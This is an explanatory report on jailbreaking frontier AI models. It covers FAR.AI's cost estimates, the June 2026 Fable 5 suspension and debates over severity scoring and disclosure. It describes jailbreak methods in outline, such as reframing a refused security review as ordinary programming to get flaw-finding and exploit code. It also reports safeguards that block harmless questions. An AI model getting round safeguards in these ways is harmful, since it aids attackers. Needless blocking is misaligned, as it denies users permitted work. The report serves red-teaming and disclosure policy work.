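The $58 figure is the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a single attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, taking into account that many of the jailbreaks were near-duplicates. In the areas where they found any, this came to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking of the models stayed the same however the researchers did the calculation, so it is more trustworthy than any one price.

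FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology in either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gleave says this is because developers started with biology and have had the longest to work on it.

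Some of that apparent strength could come from the grader, which missed a third of the successful biology answers in the human-checked sample. At that rate, even a technique that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed. The miss rate must have varied, because ten techniques reached 75% on biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, a zero for biology is weaker evidence than a zero for cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of successful answers.

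### What finding nothing means

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that combining well-known techniques is no longer an easy way to jailbreak every leading model, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of all combinations do, so some 300,000 could still work.

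FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. These cost more but work better on well-defended models. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models within weeks. If that took three weeks of full-time work, OpenAI's $50,000 would come to about $400 an hour, but only for someone who succeeded.

Government testers have also found that models are getting harder to break but can still be broken. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, reported that the institute had jailbroken every system it tested. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Several hours of expert work would deter someone acting on impulse but would hardly hinder an organised group.

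FAR.AI's comparison covers only models that companies run on their own servers, so Pliny's point about switching to a less protected model applies here too. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged.

### Newer tests

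All four companies keep changing their models, so FAR.AI's July figures apply only to the versions it tested. Gray Swan runs public jailbreaking competitions and uses them as a source of attacks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* results from November 2026, a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Gray Swan measures how often individual attacks work, whereas FAR.AI looked for reusable ones, so comparing their results can't show how much Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

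A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both of these measures. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, tries to correct for this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. It draws on five sets of tests, one of which checks whether refusals survive common jailbreaking techniques. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and plans to add more sophisticated attacks later.

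Fable 5's cautious settings interrupt harmless biology questions as well as coding. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, its safeguards treated the question as a biology risk and passed it to a weaker model. Such broad safeguards are easier to accept in biology than in programming, where dangerous code can look much like ordinary code and companies earn a large share of their money.

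## Whether jailbreaking helps safety: the Fable 5 suspension and the dispute over disclosure

Some of the blocking that Fable 5's users complain about dates from June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards and the US government restricted the model three days after its release. No earlier jailbreak report had led to a government restricting a model.

### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

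Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Pliny soon claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and the model's supposed internal instructions.

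Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It examined the screenshots and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The answers Fable 5 didn't produce may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model to which it hands sensitive requests. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which people can do with nearly any language model, but this doesn't disable the classifiers. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get something dangerous.

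That reply is plausible, but it relies on records that only Anthropic can see. The two sides also seem to have meant different things by "jailbreak". Pliny counted answers that the model was supposed to refuse, while Anthropic counted meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

No public account connects Pliny's claim with what the government did next. Officials were reacting to a separate report from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report, described the tests in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it identified flaws when the researchers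 presented the job as ordinary programming. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

### The order and the reasons for it

At least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder's summary of Axios reporting. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies also jailbroke the model. The public accounts don't explain what those companies found. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

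Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Anthropic refused. The order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone. CNAS calls this the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

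The government has explained its reasons only in outline. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. A source told Fortune (2026) that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) also reported a fuller account that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted on X. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls.

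The government may have had another reason. According to a Semafor report retold in The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. That would explain the hurry, but the report relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear what evidence the government had.

Anthropic told officials that the technique was simple, that it worked with other models and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company also argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if regulators treated every company the same way. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

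Moussouris agreed with Anthropic about the report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, so she wasn't neutral. But she had worked on security at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles, and Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy. She argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

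On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the tests and the fix showed

By then Anthropic had run the Amazon tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

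This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, because flaws that are already known, or that researchers have planted for a test, may be easy to find. A government would worry about whether the same technique could get Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report.

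Fable 5's safeguards had also failed a harder test before anyone at Amazon raised concerns. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Officials therefore already had evidence that experts could get past the safeguards, although Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

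Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more often. Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple flaws among the benign uses it doesn't intend to block.

The security benefit is harder to see. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. So an attacker may lose very little, while programmers who wanted the better model get the weaker one more often. The new classifier helped end the suspension and may stop variants of the technique that would have unlocked something worse, but nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

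### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how bad the jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
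- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example because there's no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists several examples, including a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and one that produces an example found in common tutorials, rated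 CJS-0.

Amazon's report would score roughly as follows. These are estimates from the public evidence, not official scores.

| Criterion | What is publicly known | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | 0, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, but the range of types isn't public | Unknown, probably above 0 |
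| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but producing the test scripts took manual work in several stages | Unknown, perhaps in the middle |
| Discoverability | News reports described the technique in detail | The maximum, after publication |

If Anthropic is right, only the top row matters and the score is CJS-0. If officials had evidence that the technique gave attackers something new, the other rows would count, and the publicity would raise the score. The scale can't settle the dispute without that evidence, but it shows what the two sides needed to test.

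Anthropic published the scale after the event, and the rule that decides this example matches the defence the company had already given. The rule is sensible, but the timing and the match are reasons for caution. CNAS proposed four criteria of its own while Fable 5 was still unavailable. One, like Anthropic's rule, separates severe new harms from abilities that are already available. The others are how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it survives long conversations and agentic tasks, and how many people can obtain it. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce and score each jailbreak.

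On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if somebody posts it on X. This reflects the danger fairly well, but it also means that a researcher who reports privately may get a lower score, and a slower response, than one who publishes.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the system to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. With an industry body in charge, companies are less likely to each use their own scale, but they are still not independent judges of their own products.

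### Arguments for and against jailbreaking

The main argument for jailbreaking is that it lets developers fix flaws before criminals use them. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for this because the flaw apparently gave criminals so little. The history of Anthropic's classifiers is better evidence. A universal jailbreak beat them within a week in the public challenge of February 2025. By January 2026, CNAS notes, a newer version had been through 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones. The data from the earlier challenge probably helped, but nobody has measured how much.

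Outsiders can also check what developers say about their own models. Amazon's researchers showed that Fable 5 would do work its classifiers were blocking, and Moussouris then checked whether the report justified the government's alarm. Comparisons between companies are even more useful. FAR.AI's results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that the government had suspended one of the hardest models to jailbreak, though FAR.AI may have tested it with the new classifier in place.

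The opposing argument is that public techniques help people who want to do harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Criminals also sell ready-made services built on language models. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, examined 212 of these services. Some ran uncensored models, while others sent customers' requests to commercial models with a jailbreak attached. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that sellers were reusing the name of an earlier criminal chatbot, WormGPT, for versions that ran on Grok and the open-weight model Mixtral.

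Sellers who rely on jailbreaks can presumably save work by copying public ones. But a seller with an uncensored open-weight model doesn't need a jailbreak. Keeping every technique secret would therefore hinder only part of the trade, and would matter most for the strongest commercial models.

The Fable 5 case better supports two other objections. Fixing the jailbreak burdened ordinary programmers, and the report provoked what looks, on the public evidence, like an overreaction. Publicity didn't cause that overreaction, since hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product after Amazon's findings reached officials privately. When Pliny announced a jailbreak publicly, the response was a rebuttal from a spokesperson. A mistaken view of how serious a jailbreak is can do damage even if the technique stays secret.

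### Publishing, disclosing or withholding

Immediate publication lets everyone examine the evidence. Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and responded within days, and if its assessment was right, posting them did little harm. Posting a working universal jailbreak for weapons questions would be much worse.

Pliny seems to have accepted some version of this. Pliny had earlier described posting jailbreaks as a public service, but in July 2026 claimed to have a universal technique and decided to withhold it. Withholding a technique keeps it from criminals only until someone else finds it, and outsiders can't check whether it exists.

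Coordinated disclosure ought to avoid both problems, but the developer has to accept the report. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a technique. It has argued that a disclosure programme isn't the right answer because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

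OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties accept jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, but their confidentiality agreements forbid participants from publishing without permission, even after the flaw is fixed. It isn't clear that a participant could warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A researcher who won't sign can keep quiet or, as many do, post on X.

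The programme that Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension is much less restrictive than its weapons programme. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Submissions are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference between the programmes better than the level of risk does. If they are right, the suspension led to one clear improvement, but only for cyber jailbreaks of Anthropic's model.

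They want every developer to run a year-round programme and publish its rules for judging severity. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals against a developer's severity grading.

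In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and help the finder publish later with credit and a reward. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in computer security since 1988, taking reports of software flaws and arranging fixes among the companies affected. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers don't have to respond to the reports.

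A clearinghouse might have helped with Fable 5. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match what was in Amazon's report, so the basic comparison took hours rather than weeks. Officials had reason to doubt that result from the company they were about to restrict, but they might have believed it from somebody with no product to protect. CNAS's plan for government testing could have served the same purpose, though in this case officials would have been checking a claim they had already acted on. Either the clearinghouse or the government testers would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.

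FAR.AI tests models for developers, so Gleave has a professional interest in how companies treat outside testers. He has unusually good contacts at the companies, but reports that even FAR.AI gets no guarantee that they will act on its findings. One possible reason is legal liability. The article cites scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone sue them for negligence.

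### Legal protection for testers

Testers face legal risks too, since trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of account suspensions or lawsuits discourages useful research. They asked companies to commit to not taking legal action against good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, or suspending their accounts. Their follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), added proposals for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

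A good-faith tester is hard to tell from a criminal because both may send the same prompts. Their conduct afterwards is a better guide, since a company can check whether someone reported the flaw promptly and kept the dangerous details private, or sold it, without guessing at motives. Hobbyists like Pliny would be harder to classify. Posting a jailbreak for everyone at once would probably fall outside a protection that depends on following disclosure rules, and withholding it from everyone, including the developer, wouldn't obviously qualify either.
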